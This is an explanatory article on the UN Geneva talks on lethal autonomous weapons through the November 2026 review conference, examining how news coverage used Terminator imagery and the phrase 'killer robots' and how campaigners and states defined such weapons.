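# Terminator Pictures in News Coverage of the UN "Killer Robots" Talks

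## What are the Geneva talks about, and what have they decided?

Since 2014 governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while headline writers and campaigners call them "killer robots". Many news organisations have illustrated their reports on the talks with pictures of the Terminator or described the weapons in science-fiction terms. The talks have so far produced no treaty. In November 2026 the participating states agreed to keep working until 2028 and left open whether the result will be binding.

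The Terminator, from James Cameron's 1984 film of that name and its sequels, is a human-shaped machine with a metal skeleton under living skin. Skynet, a military computer system that became self-aware and turned on humanity, sends it back in time to kill the mother of the future leader of the human resistance. A reader who sees its metal skull above a report from Geneva could reasonably conclude that the diplomats are discussing humanoid soldiers or a computer system that rebels against its makers.

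### The treaty and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its prohibitions are in five attached protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. One bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The others deal with landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, unexploded munitions left behind after a war, and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Most governments that want law on autonomous weapons have had a sixth protocol in mind.

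The convention has 128 member states. They meet every year and hold a larger review conference roughly every five years. That interval comes from a recommendation by the first review conference, which the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) quotes.

Members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement by objecting. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that any deal was likely to rest on a low common denominator. Members must also adopt an agenda and rules of procedure by consensus before they can meet formally, so a government can delay work on a weapon without debating the weapon itself. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, described how Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure in November 2024 unless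 the meeting restricted observers' participation, and members met informally instead. The following year's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the draft final report.

One argument for staying with the CCW is that the United States, Russia and China all belong to it, and rules they have accepted are more likely to affect the weapons they build. Governments that lost patience with the convention in the past went outside it to negotiate the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. None of those three countries has joined either treaty.

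### What a "lethal autonomous weapons system" is

A common starting point is a US Defense Department directive of November 2012, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". "Engage" here means attack. A person still launches the weapon or switches it on, but does not choose the particular target or the moment of attack. The definition covers a drone that patrols an area and attacks whatever its software classifies as an enemy vehicle, but not one whose pilot watches a video feed and fires the missile, however far away the pilot is.

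States and campaigners have proposed competing definitions, and for years the talks went on without an agreed one. By December 2025 the government experts had provisionally settled on wording close to the American definition. Their running draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts added the proviso that no part of the draft has consensus until the whole draft does.

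The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has pressed for a treaty, describes these weapons more plainly. Its paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* says they "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", and warns that their users will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike. None of these descriptions requires a weapon to look human, be self-aware or use artificial intelligence.

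### From the first mandate to the expert group

Part of the pressure for talks came from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch, the British group Article 36, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and several other non-governmental organisations formed the coalition in October 2012 and launched it in London in April 2013. It first asked for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and now calls for new international law to ensure human control over the use of force.

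CCW members took up the subject in November 2013. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that they instructed their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts the following year to discuss the new technologies involved. The decision did not commit anyone to a result. By the UN's count, 87 countries attended the meeting, held on 13–16 May 2014. Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016, and each of the three produced a report for the members.

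In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference formalized the work by setting up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every member state, and most of its speakers are diplomats and officials presenting their governments' positions. In 2019 CCW members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles from the group's work, including that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them.

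Members expected a report from the group in time for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but the group could not agree on one. The chair issued a summary instead, which Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* describes. At the conference, many governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and the consensus rule allowed them to block it. The conference told the group to continue its work and to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a 2022 United Nations document that quotes the decision.

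In November 2023 the members gave the group the somewhat more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a 2025 United Nations document. In diplomacy, "instrument" can mean a treaty, a political declaration or most things in between. The mandate explicitly left the choice open, so a government could help draft the elements while still refusing to be bound by them.

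The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reported the adoption to a preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference. His hosts praised the result as an important basis for the conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the same report heavily watered down and blamed those two governments. Both assessments can be right, because a report that must satisfy every member can be weak even if the agreement is real.

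### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had hoped for a binding agreement within the year. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that, in a video message on the first day, he urged members to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

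A large majority of the states that took a position wanted binding law. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 by the middle of the week in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100 in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), so the campaign's figure does not look inflated. Supporters differed over the timetable. Løvold reported that a clear majority had initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

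Reuters named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey were also resisting binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany favoured an "international instrument" over a binding protocol.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. It also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations negotiated a text informally instead, but they still needed Russia's agreement to adopt it. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR reporting that Stanciuc cites.

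The text then weakened in stages. The fullest account is Løvold's, which deserves some caution because the bargaining took place behind closed doors and he writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. He reported that by Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal to negotiate a protocol was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption.

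At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft no longer promised a treaty. Members would instead agree to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which was very nearly what Guterres had asked for on Monday. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., the draft contained neither the word nor the phrase. The treaty's supporters accepted the changes because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

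The 128 members agreed, some time after four in the morning on 21 November, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law. A group of government experts is to report back in 2028. The quotation is Løvold's. The Associated Press and Politico also gave the verb as "elaborate", and Politico reported that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

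Members used the verb "elaborate" in 2021 as well as in 2026, but what they asked the experts for changed, from "possible measures" in 2021 to "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. The experts now have to produce a whole document, which is a small step forward for five years' work. Its legal force is still as undecided as it was in 2023, and members will again need consensus to adopt it.

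Accounts differ mainly in which half of this outcome they stress. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, announced a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" and called it a significant step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the ministry's release. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, spoke of a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could look half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the Campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

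Critics worry mainly that time is running out. Reuters described growing alarm over the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The Associated Press was more guarded, reporting activists' view that drones able to strike targets independently had been used in a few instances but not yet widely deployed. If that is right, rules could become harder to set during two more years of drafting. Some observers and former military officials therefore told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the present UN framework, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. A treaty made that way would not need Russian or US consent, but it would probably not bind either country.

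## How did the Terminator become the usual picture of the talks?

Journalists compared autonomous weapons with the Terminator years before diplomats in Geneva took up the subject. In *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, dated such references to 2007. That was six years before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched and seven before the first meeting. When the talks began, editors therefore already had a familiar picture for weapons that most delegations regarded as still in the future. Few headlines named the film, however. Far more used "killer robots", the phrase the Campaign had chosen for its name.

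### Reports on the first meeting

On the opening day, 13 May 2014, the news agency AFP sent out *UN talks take aim at 'killer robots'* (Fowler, 2014), which began with armies of "Terminator-like warriors" destroying everything in their path while other robots fired from the sky. It repeated campaigners' warning that this could become real without a ban. As a real equivalent, it gave a Samsung sentry robot in South Korea that can spot unusual activity, question intruders and, once a controller authorises it, shoot them. The version on the science news site Phys.org had photographs of three drones, a bomb-disposal robot in Libya and a mock robot from the Campaign's 2013 launch in London, but no picture from a film.

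Some outlets put the film in the headline. IBTimes UK's *Terminator 2* announced the meeting in advance under the headline "Terminator 2: UN Talks Focus on Killer Robots". It called the subject "Terminator 2-style technology" and compared campaigners' concerns with the film's plot. IBTimes UK's *Killer Robots* appeared earlier, when campaigners were asking for talks to begin. It mentioned "Sci-Fi Weapons" in its headline and Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator in the line below. Both articles are mostly ordinary accounts of what campaigners and governments wanted.

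Carpenter recorded several more examples. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN", an allusion to the subtitle of the second Terminator film, but illustrated it with a still from *RoboCop*, the 1987 film about a murdered policeman rebuilt as a cyborg. Reuters used a similar headline with an image from *The Terminator*. A few reports showed Cylons, the robots that try to exterminate humanity in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. Mashable wrote that "the robopocalypse might be coming". When the UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, said in late August 2014 that autonomous weapons should be outlawed, news of her remarks appeared with a stock picture of attacking Terminators.

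In these examples the Terminator is one of several screen robots, though probably the one most readers would recognise. It also appeared inside the meeting, where Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, one of the invited experts, began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2*. Carpenter took this as a jab at the campaigners.

### Counting the headlines

The Campaign's lists of press coverage allow a rough count. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, published them in her reports on the Geneva meetings. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) listed 40 items for the first meeting. Thirty-four of the headlines used "killer robots" or its French or Italian equivalent. Only two named a film character: PC World's "Ban killer Robocops before it's too late" and the Russian broadcaster RT's "Terminator judgment day?"

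Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, listed 28 English-language print items on the April 2015 meeting. The phrase "killer robots" appeared in 24 of the headlines, and none mentioned a film. For November 2017, when the Group of Governmental Experts first met, Wareham's *Report on Activities* counted at least 369 articles, 161 of them in English. Those 161 articles had 130 separate headlines, and reprints of agency stories account for nearly all of the difference. For April 2018, Wareham's *Report on Activities* listed 58 English headlines.

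| Meeting | Items counted | "Killer robots" in headline | Terminator, Skynet or RoboCop in headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 40 | 34 (85%) | 2 |
| April 2015 | 28 | 24 (86%) | 0 |
| November 2017 | 130 | 73 (56%) | 3 |
| April 2018 | 58 | 41 (71%) | 0 |
| All four | 256 | 172 (67%) | 5 (2%) |

The count includes the singular "killer robot". The 2014 row covers all languages on the list, while the other rows cover only English. In one of the Spanish headlines from 2015, the site Pulzo named both Terminator and Robocop and said such robots were already under development.

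The lists are selective. Wareham described the first as "by no means a complete record", and it leaves out the Reuters story that Carpenter saw with a Terminator picture. People who work for a campaign with "killer robots" in its name may have searched for that phrase, which would inflate its share. Even so, 172 headlines against five is a wide gap, and a fairer sample would probably still show one.

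However, headlines are a poor guide to the rest of an article. Mashable's reference to the robopocalypse came under the plain headline "UN Considers Banning Killer Robots". Two of the English articles from 2015 mentioned the Terminator in their opening lines but not in their headlines, and New Scientist began its report with "You will be exterminated!", an echo of the Daleks in *Doctor Who*. The lists also contain no pictures, so although they show that headlines used the phrase much more often than they mentioned the film, they can't show how often a Terminator appeared above the text. The evidence for that is still a small number of examples, most of which Carpenter picked out because they were striking.

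### Why editors reached for film robots

The Terminator became the usual picture partly out of habit. By 2014 reporters had been using *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to explain military robotics for seven years, so a journalist new to the subject would have found the comparison in the first few articles they read.

Writers often had no say in how their articles looked. Carpenter pointed out that editors normally choose the headlines, subheadings and images for opinion pieces. Writers told her they were surprised and dismayed to see their arguments presented with Hollywood references.

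Editors also had no news photographs of autonomous weapons to use. According to Wareham, most delegations at the first meeting understood these to be weapons that nobody had yet developed. An editor could use a picture of something related, as Phys.org did with its drones and bomb-disposal robot, but the talks were not about remotely piloted drones. Photographs of diplomats at their desks were accurate but dull. Film stills and stock illustrations of fighting robots were easy to find, and readers could tell from them at once that the article was about machines that kill.

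News agencies then spread the same wording. In November 2017 an Associated Press report with "killer robots" in its headline ran in more than a dozen other outlets, including ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC, and two AFP reports on the same meeting together ran in about a dozen more. An agency's wording could therefore reach readers on several continents within a day, although each outlet could choose its own picture.

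### How the Campaign came to use the name

Established disarmament organisations at first avoided the subject. In 2009 a group of scientists and philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to warn about armed robots, but the organisations it asked for help turned it down. Carpenter, who studied how such groups choose their causes, attributed this to the hype around the weapons, which made the organisations fear that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears. The earliest statement on autonomous weapons from a non-governmental organisation conceded that some people might dismiss such robots as "science fiction", then argued that they were coming ever closer to the battlefield.

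By the end of 2012, organisations of the same kind had adopted the popular term. Human Rights Watch subtitled its November report, *Losing Humanity*, "The Case Against Killer Robots", and the new coalition put "killer robots" in its name.

According to Carpenter, campaigners could not escape the science fiction, so they decided to use it. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, told her that they had learned from Tyrion Lannister, a dwarf in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". He thought that a speaker who never mentioned science fiction was avoiding an obvious subject, and that it was better to bring it up and then move on to the real world.

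Wareham told Carpenter that the Campaign had said in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator, and that it kept repeating the point. She saw the "silly headlines" as a sign that the media still treated the issue immaturely. Campaigners thought ordinary people would understand "killer robots", and reserved the phrase for press releases and the public. They used the terms "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" with governments and military lawyers. The second term refers to the demand that people keep real control over whom or what a weapon attacks.

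Carpenter's chronology refutes the idea that the Campaign brought the Terminator into the coverage. It is weaker on the origin of the name "killer robots", because her evidence from 2007 consists of references to films and television, and she does not document who first used the name for these weapons. Garlasco's remark implies that campaigners adopted a label other people were already using. The journalist Rose Eveleth, whom Carpenter quotes from The Atlantic, nevertheless considered choosing it the smartest thing the movement had done.

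The Campaign tried to soften the name with humour. Its mascot was a friendly, unarmed robot called David Wreckham, and its logo combined gears with crosshairs and had no red-eyed skull. Wareham wanted people to see that campaigners love robots and object only to arming them. Readers did not always get the joke. AFP captioned its photograph from the London launch "A mock 'killer robot'". If the machine in it is the mascot, as the place and date suggest, AFP presented the friendly robot as an example of what the Campaign wanted to ban.

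### Did campaigners avoid the films themselves?

Carpenter went further and argued that, apart from its name, the Campaign had generally avoided science-fiction metaphors. She wrote that no campaigner at the May 2014 meeting invoked Robocop or the Terminator in arguments on the floor. She was close to the people she was defending. Wareham's report lists her in the Geneva delegation as a consultant to Article 36, one of the Campaign's founding organisations.

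Her claim holds only in part. Amnesty International's *Stopping the killer robots before its too late*, which went online as the May 2014 meeting ended, opens by asking readers to picture "Terminator-like automatons" killing civilians in a distant war. The next paragraph describes "Robocop-like police" shooting at peaceful protesters. Amnesty then concedes that these scenes might be "the stuff of Hollywood blockbuster fantasy" but argues that the technology will not be science fiction for much longer. The last sentence returns to a "Sci-Fi dystopia where killer robots run amok".

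Amnesty was a member of the Campaign at the time. It calls itself part of the Campaign on the same page, and Wareham named it as a co-founder and listed four of its people in the delegation. The comparisons are in Amnesty's own text on its own website, so they can't be blamed on an outside editor. Between the two scenes and the closing line, Amnesty includes a good deal of sober material on policing standards and the laws of war, which is very much the method Garlasco recommended. But it also uses the films to show the reader what a future without a ban would look like, not just to attract attention.

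Wareham's report also suggests that playful coverage troubled campaigners less than her comment about silly headlines implies. She noted that "some had fun with the headlines". Her examples were the technology site The Verge, which had written that "puny humans" were meeting to decide the robots' fate, and her own employer, Human Rights Watch. So Carpenter is right about the Campaign's formal statements and branding, but her description does not fit everything its members wrote for the public.

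### "Slaughterbots" and the attempt to change the picture

The most successful attempt to replace the Terminator was also science fiction. In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about seven minutes. Its weapons are palm-sized drones that carry explosives and use facial recognition to hunt people down. They have no faces or limbs, and they obey the people who launched them instead of revolting against their makers.

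Russell took the film to Geneva to show at the UN, and it went viral. Of the 130 English headlines from that month on Wareham's list, 18 name the film and three name the Terminator or Skynet. Drones also became much more common, appearing in 22 of the 130 headlines, compared with a single French one among the 40 items from 2014. The share of headlines with "killer robots" was at its lowest in 2017, perhaps because many editors wrote about "slaughterbots" or "killer drones" instead.

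Writers still mentioned the older film. The technology site The Next Web recommended the new one by writing that it "makes The Terminator look like a Disney film". Another site, Hot Hardware, reported reassurances from the talks' chairman, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, and wrote in its headline that "Killer Skynet Robots" would not rule over humans. Both sites used the Terminator films to explain what the subject was not, or how much worse it was, and so kept reminding readers of them. One commentator on the blogging site Medium wanted to drop the popular name as well, and argued that regulation required people to "move past" it.

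The effect on headlines was short-lived. None of the 58 English headlines that Wareham listed for April 2018, five months later, mentions *Slaughterbots* or drones, and the share with "killer robots" had risen from 56% to 71%. Part of the reason was that researchers had called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a laboratory it had opened with an arms manufacturer, and editors from the BBC to Newsweek described the dispute as one about killer robots. The film had given journalists a better picture, but it was tied to one news event, and they went back to the established phrase afterwards.

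### Pictures from November 2026

Reports on the Seventh Review Conference had several kinds of picture. *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (Foulkes, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, had a photograph of an armed robot that Turkish defence companies had developed and shown in Duzce that April. Newsweek's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) had a photograph of delegates at the conference. The Next Web, which had mentioned the Terminator and Disney nine years earlier, illustrated Stanciuc's article with a picture of the avenue of flags at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters.

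JusticeInfo, a specialist site that covers war crimes and international courts, stayed closest to the old style. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) is a serious article about civilian protection and the prospects for a treaty, yet it appeared with a Shutterstock image whose file name begins "killer-robots-army".

Four pictures are too few to show that the press has stopped using the Terminator. Carpenter collected her 2014 examples because they came from science fiction, whereas nobody selected the 2026 articles for that reason, so comparing the two exaggerates any change. Ordinary photographs were also available in 2014, such as Phys.org's picture of drones. A real change is plausible, though, because editors can now get photographs of armed robots and of drones in use in several wars. Confirming it would require counting pictures across the same outlets in both years.

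The name has lasted. "Killer robot" or "killer robots" is in the headlines of all four of those articles, Euronews' *Countries to decide future of ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026), and NPR's report on the outcome, *Killer robots* (2026). Imogen Foulkes, who wrote both NPR reports, had covered the talks under headlines with the phrase in 2015, for the humanitarian news service IRIN, and in 2017, for Swissinfo.

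## Which weapons did campaigners and diplomats have in mind?

Campaigners and most diplomats now use "autonomous weapon" to mean a fairly simple weapon that a person switches on and that fires when its sensors detect something matching a stored description. In 2014 many of them meant more advanced machines that did not yet exist. France expected the weapons to teach themselves and behave unpredictably. Britain adopted a definition so demanding that Stuart Russell, the researcher behind *Slaughterbots*, doubted whether any weapon could meet it.

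### How a sensor-triggered weapon works

A person first activates the weapon, usually after deciding what kind of target it should look for and where. Its sensors, such as cameras, heat detectors or radar, then scan the area. Software compares their readings with a target profile, a stored description such as the outline of a tank or the heat of its engine. If the match is close enough, the weapon attacks without needing anyone's approval. Raja Chatila of France's national research centre described a similar sequence to delegates at the first meeting in May 2014. According to Wareham, he divided autonomy into collecting data through sensors, interpreting the data, deciding and acting.

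The person who activates the weapon knows the target profile and the rough area, but not exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The Campaign treats this gap as the essential feature. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* describes a period after activation in which sensor processing, not a human, determines what is hit, when and where.

Such a weapon does not need a human shape, consciousness or hostility to people, which are the Terminator's best-known traits. It can kill the wrong people while working as designed, because civilian objects sometimes resemble military ones.

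An invented example shows how often this could happen. Suppose an area holds 5 tanks and 200 tractors, and a weapon built to attack tanks scans each vehicle once. It matches 95% of the tanks and wrongly matches 2% of the tractors. On average, it makes 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 correct attacks and 200 × 0.02 = 4 wrong ones. About 46% of its attacks (4 out of 8.75) hit tractors.

The weapon classifies each kind of vehicle correctly at least 95% of the time, yet nearly half its attacks are mistakes, because there are forty times as many tractors as tanks. With only 20 tractors, the share of wrong attacks would fall to about 8%. If the tanks drove away before the weapon arrived, every attack would be wrong, even though the software worked as well as before. A commander therefore has to know what else is in the area and how long that will stay the same. The GGE on LAWS responded to this problem in its December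 2025 draft by asking states to restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own.

### What the Campaign meant

Campaigners compared autonomous weapons with simple sensor-triggered ones from early on. Article 36, the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban, linked autonomous weapons to existing munitions that use sensors to find their targets. Carpenter's article for Good Authority quotes Article 36's argument that weapons "triggered automatically by the presence or proximity of their victim" can rarely distinguish soldiers from civilians.

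Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch described the weapons differently in 2013, the year the Campaign launched. "Stealth bombers and armored vehicles—not Terminators", he said in Mother Jones' *Lethal Battlefield Robots*, which the magazine illustrated with a picture credited to 20th Century Fox. The vehicles described in the article suggest what he meant. They included the X-47B, an unmanned and unarmed US Navy jet; Taranis, a British experimental warplane; and Crusher, a truck-like combat vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University. Although Goose rejected the Terminator's shape, he was still talking about future weapons. The article described fully autonomous killer robots as weaponry that "doesn't actually exist yet".

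Some campaigners worried about much more intelligent machines. Mark Gubrud, then a researcher at Princeton, told the magazine that people would not understand "something as complex as a humanlike intelligence" and asked why anyone would build one and then arm it. He went to Geneva the following year with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's delegation. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the committee, worried instead that robots' sensors were so poor that a statue, or a dog on its hind legs, could register as a person.

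By the first Geneva meeting, Article 36 was also speaking mainly about future weapons. Boillot (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems*, asked governments to express concern over "future weapons that could operate without meaningful human control". But she asked them to explain how people control existing weapons too, especially those the governments called "automatic" or "semi-autonomous". Article 36 treated current practice as a guide to what the law should require of later weapons.

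In its November 2017 statement to the expert group, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots addressed only future weapons. It wanted a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and argued that such weapons could probably never reproduce the human characteristics needed to comply with the laws of war. This argument compared the weapon with a human soldier, whereas Article 36 had earlier compared it with a munition. Both arguments support human control, but the Campaign's makes it easy to imagine a robot taking the soldier's place.

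### The dispute over Patriot missiles

Chris Jenks, a law professor who had researched drones for the Pentagon, thought the Campaign was overlooking weapons that already existed. In Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*, he argued that its working definition, a system that can select and engage targets without human intervention, covered automated defences such as the US Patriot missile system. In 2003 a Patriot battery in Iraq misidentified a Royal Air Force jet as a missile and shot it down, killing its two crew.

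Soon after the December 2016 decision to set up the expert group, Wareham replied that Patriot systems were "absolutely not" covered by the proposed ban. She said the ban was pre-emptive and that governments would decide the definitions.

Jenks had the better argument about the wording. A definition based on selecting and engaging targets covers old and defensive weapons too, if they can fire without a person's approval. Wareham's argument was stronger on what governments might accept. At the 2014 meeting, the Czech delegation had said it could agree to ban search-and-destroy weapons with no human involved, but not automated defence against aircraft. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, had warned the same meeting that requiring meaningful human control could cast doubt on many existing systems.

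Stop Killer Robots has since changed its definition and its demand. It now counts a weapon as autonomous if it finds and attacks its target using "sensor inputs, rather than direct human inputs". It has dropped the words "future" and "fully" from the definition, and a Patriot battery firing without human approval would seem to meet it. But it now uses "killer robots" only for autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control, so a missile defence system could be an autonomous weapon without being a killer robot. It wants a treaty to prohibit killer robots and regulate other autonomous weapons.

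The definition still excludes much military technology that people often discuss under the same heading. It leaves out weapons that need a human operator's approval for each attack, even when software has found the target. It also leaves out computerised rifle sights that lock on to a target the shooter has chosen. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems and the US Project Maven are excluded because they recommend targets but are not weapons.

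Some of the old emphasis on the future remains. On the same page, the Campaign says there are no verified reports yet of anyone using weapons that choose the target, time and place of an attack by sensor processing without human approval. If Jenks is right about Patriot, that claim is hard to reconcile with so broad a definition. In *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Arab News, 2026), AFP stated without qualification that countries were already developing and using weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention. The Campaign and AFP may be counting different weapons.

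### The Red Cross's approach

The International Committee of the Red Cross avoided much of this difficulty by focusing on what a weapon does rather than how advanced it is. According to Wareham, it told delegates at the 2014 meeting that no clear line separated automated weapons from autonomous ones. It suggested looking instead at "critical functions" (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) and at existing weapons that performed them. Its general definition follows the same approach, covering any weapon, old or new, that selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

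In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) moved still closer to Article 36's early comparison with landmines. The paper proposed banning lethal autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The 1997 mine-ban treaty defines an anti-personnel mine in almost the same words.

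For other targets, the Red Cross wanted to restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus used for a time to carry soldiers. An army could lawfully attack the bus while it carried troops, but a weapon activated then might strike it later, when it was full of civilians. The rule would allow the tank-hunting weapon in the invented example but would not by itself protect the tractors, so the Red Cross also wanted weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable.

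### What diplomats described in 2014

Several major powers insisted that the talks were about weapons that did not exist. Russia spoke of "future and not existing types of weapons" at the first meeting, and Britain said the discussions did not concern existing or remotely operated systems. A year later, Michael Meier excluded both remotely piloted aircraft and "other existing weapons systems" in the U.S. Delegation's *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015). Wareham's answer about Patriot therefore matched the scope these governments had set.

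Stephen Townley, the State Department official who led the American delegation in 2014, thought that delegates had the wrong kind of weapon in mind. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate* quotes a statement in which he said that the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" too often evoked "a humanoid machine independently selecting targets for engagement" in a complex city. He wanted the meeting to concentrate on how technology was likely to develop, "not images from popular culture". AFP's report by Fowler paraphrased him as saying that the Terminator image was misleading. That was a reasonable interpretation, but neither source quotes him naming the film. Townley also had a policy to defend, since US officials considered talk of a ban premature.

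Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, spoke as an invited expert. According to Wareham, he told delegates "don't anthropomorphize machines" and explained that machines respond to inputs from their environment and do not make "decisions" of their own. The US delegation then said that people set the criteria and machines match inputs against them. This fairly describes a target profile, so delegates had heard how a sensor-triggered weapon works by the end of the first day. The Netherlands had also described the "core of the matter" in almost the same words as the American directive of 2012.

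The warnings were needed, because other speakers at the same meeting drew on myths and fiction. Brazil cited the Golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend, and its ambassador called Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics "fundamental". Sierra Leone warned that Frankenstein's monster might return to haunt its creator. Canada asked about soldiers who become emotionally attached to robots and saw competing moral duties to robots and to civilians. The French researcher Jean-Paul Laumond also gave a talk on the state of humanoid robotics. He described actual research, but the subject probably did not discourage delegates from picturing a robot soldier.

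France had a demanding idea of autonomy, although it considered a definition "premature". It excluded existing automated and remotely controlled systems. In its view, an autonomous weapon would act unpredictably and without human supervision, adapt to changing surroundings, and use artificial intelligence able to teach itself. The tank-hunting weapon in the example would probably not have qualified because, although it attacks without supervision, it works from a fixed profile and doesn't learn.

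### The British definition and the "empty set"

Britain defined "autonomous" even more narrowly. Russell criticised its definition before the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee on 15 June 2023. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records him saying that Britain applied the word to machines "capable of accepting higher-level intent", meaning roughly that they could take a general aim and work out for themselves how to achieve it. Britain called a weapon "automated" if it followed identifiable rules, however complicated.

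Britain could therefore promise not to develop autonomous weapons without giving up most of what other countries meant by the term. Russell said Britain was renouncing only "weapons that may never exist". He said the definition would also obstruct a treaty, because negotiators normally begin with a broad category and then specify which weapons in it to ban. If the category already requires something like human intelligence, it contains no weapons to ban, and the drafters have "defined the empty set". In 2016 Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, had cited the difficulty of defining these weapons as a reason not to act, telling researchers that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define".

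Russell wants a ban, and the comparison with human intelligence is his own interpretation of the British wording. A looser reading of "accepting higher-level intent" might include software that acts on instructions in ordinary language. Such software is much more common now than when he spoke. But he was right that the British definition differed from the American one, which sets no such condition.

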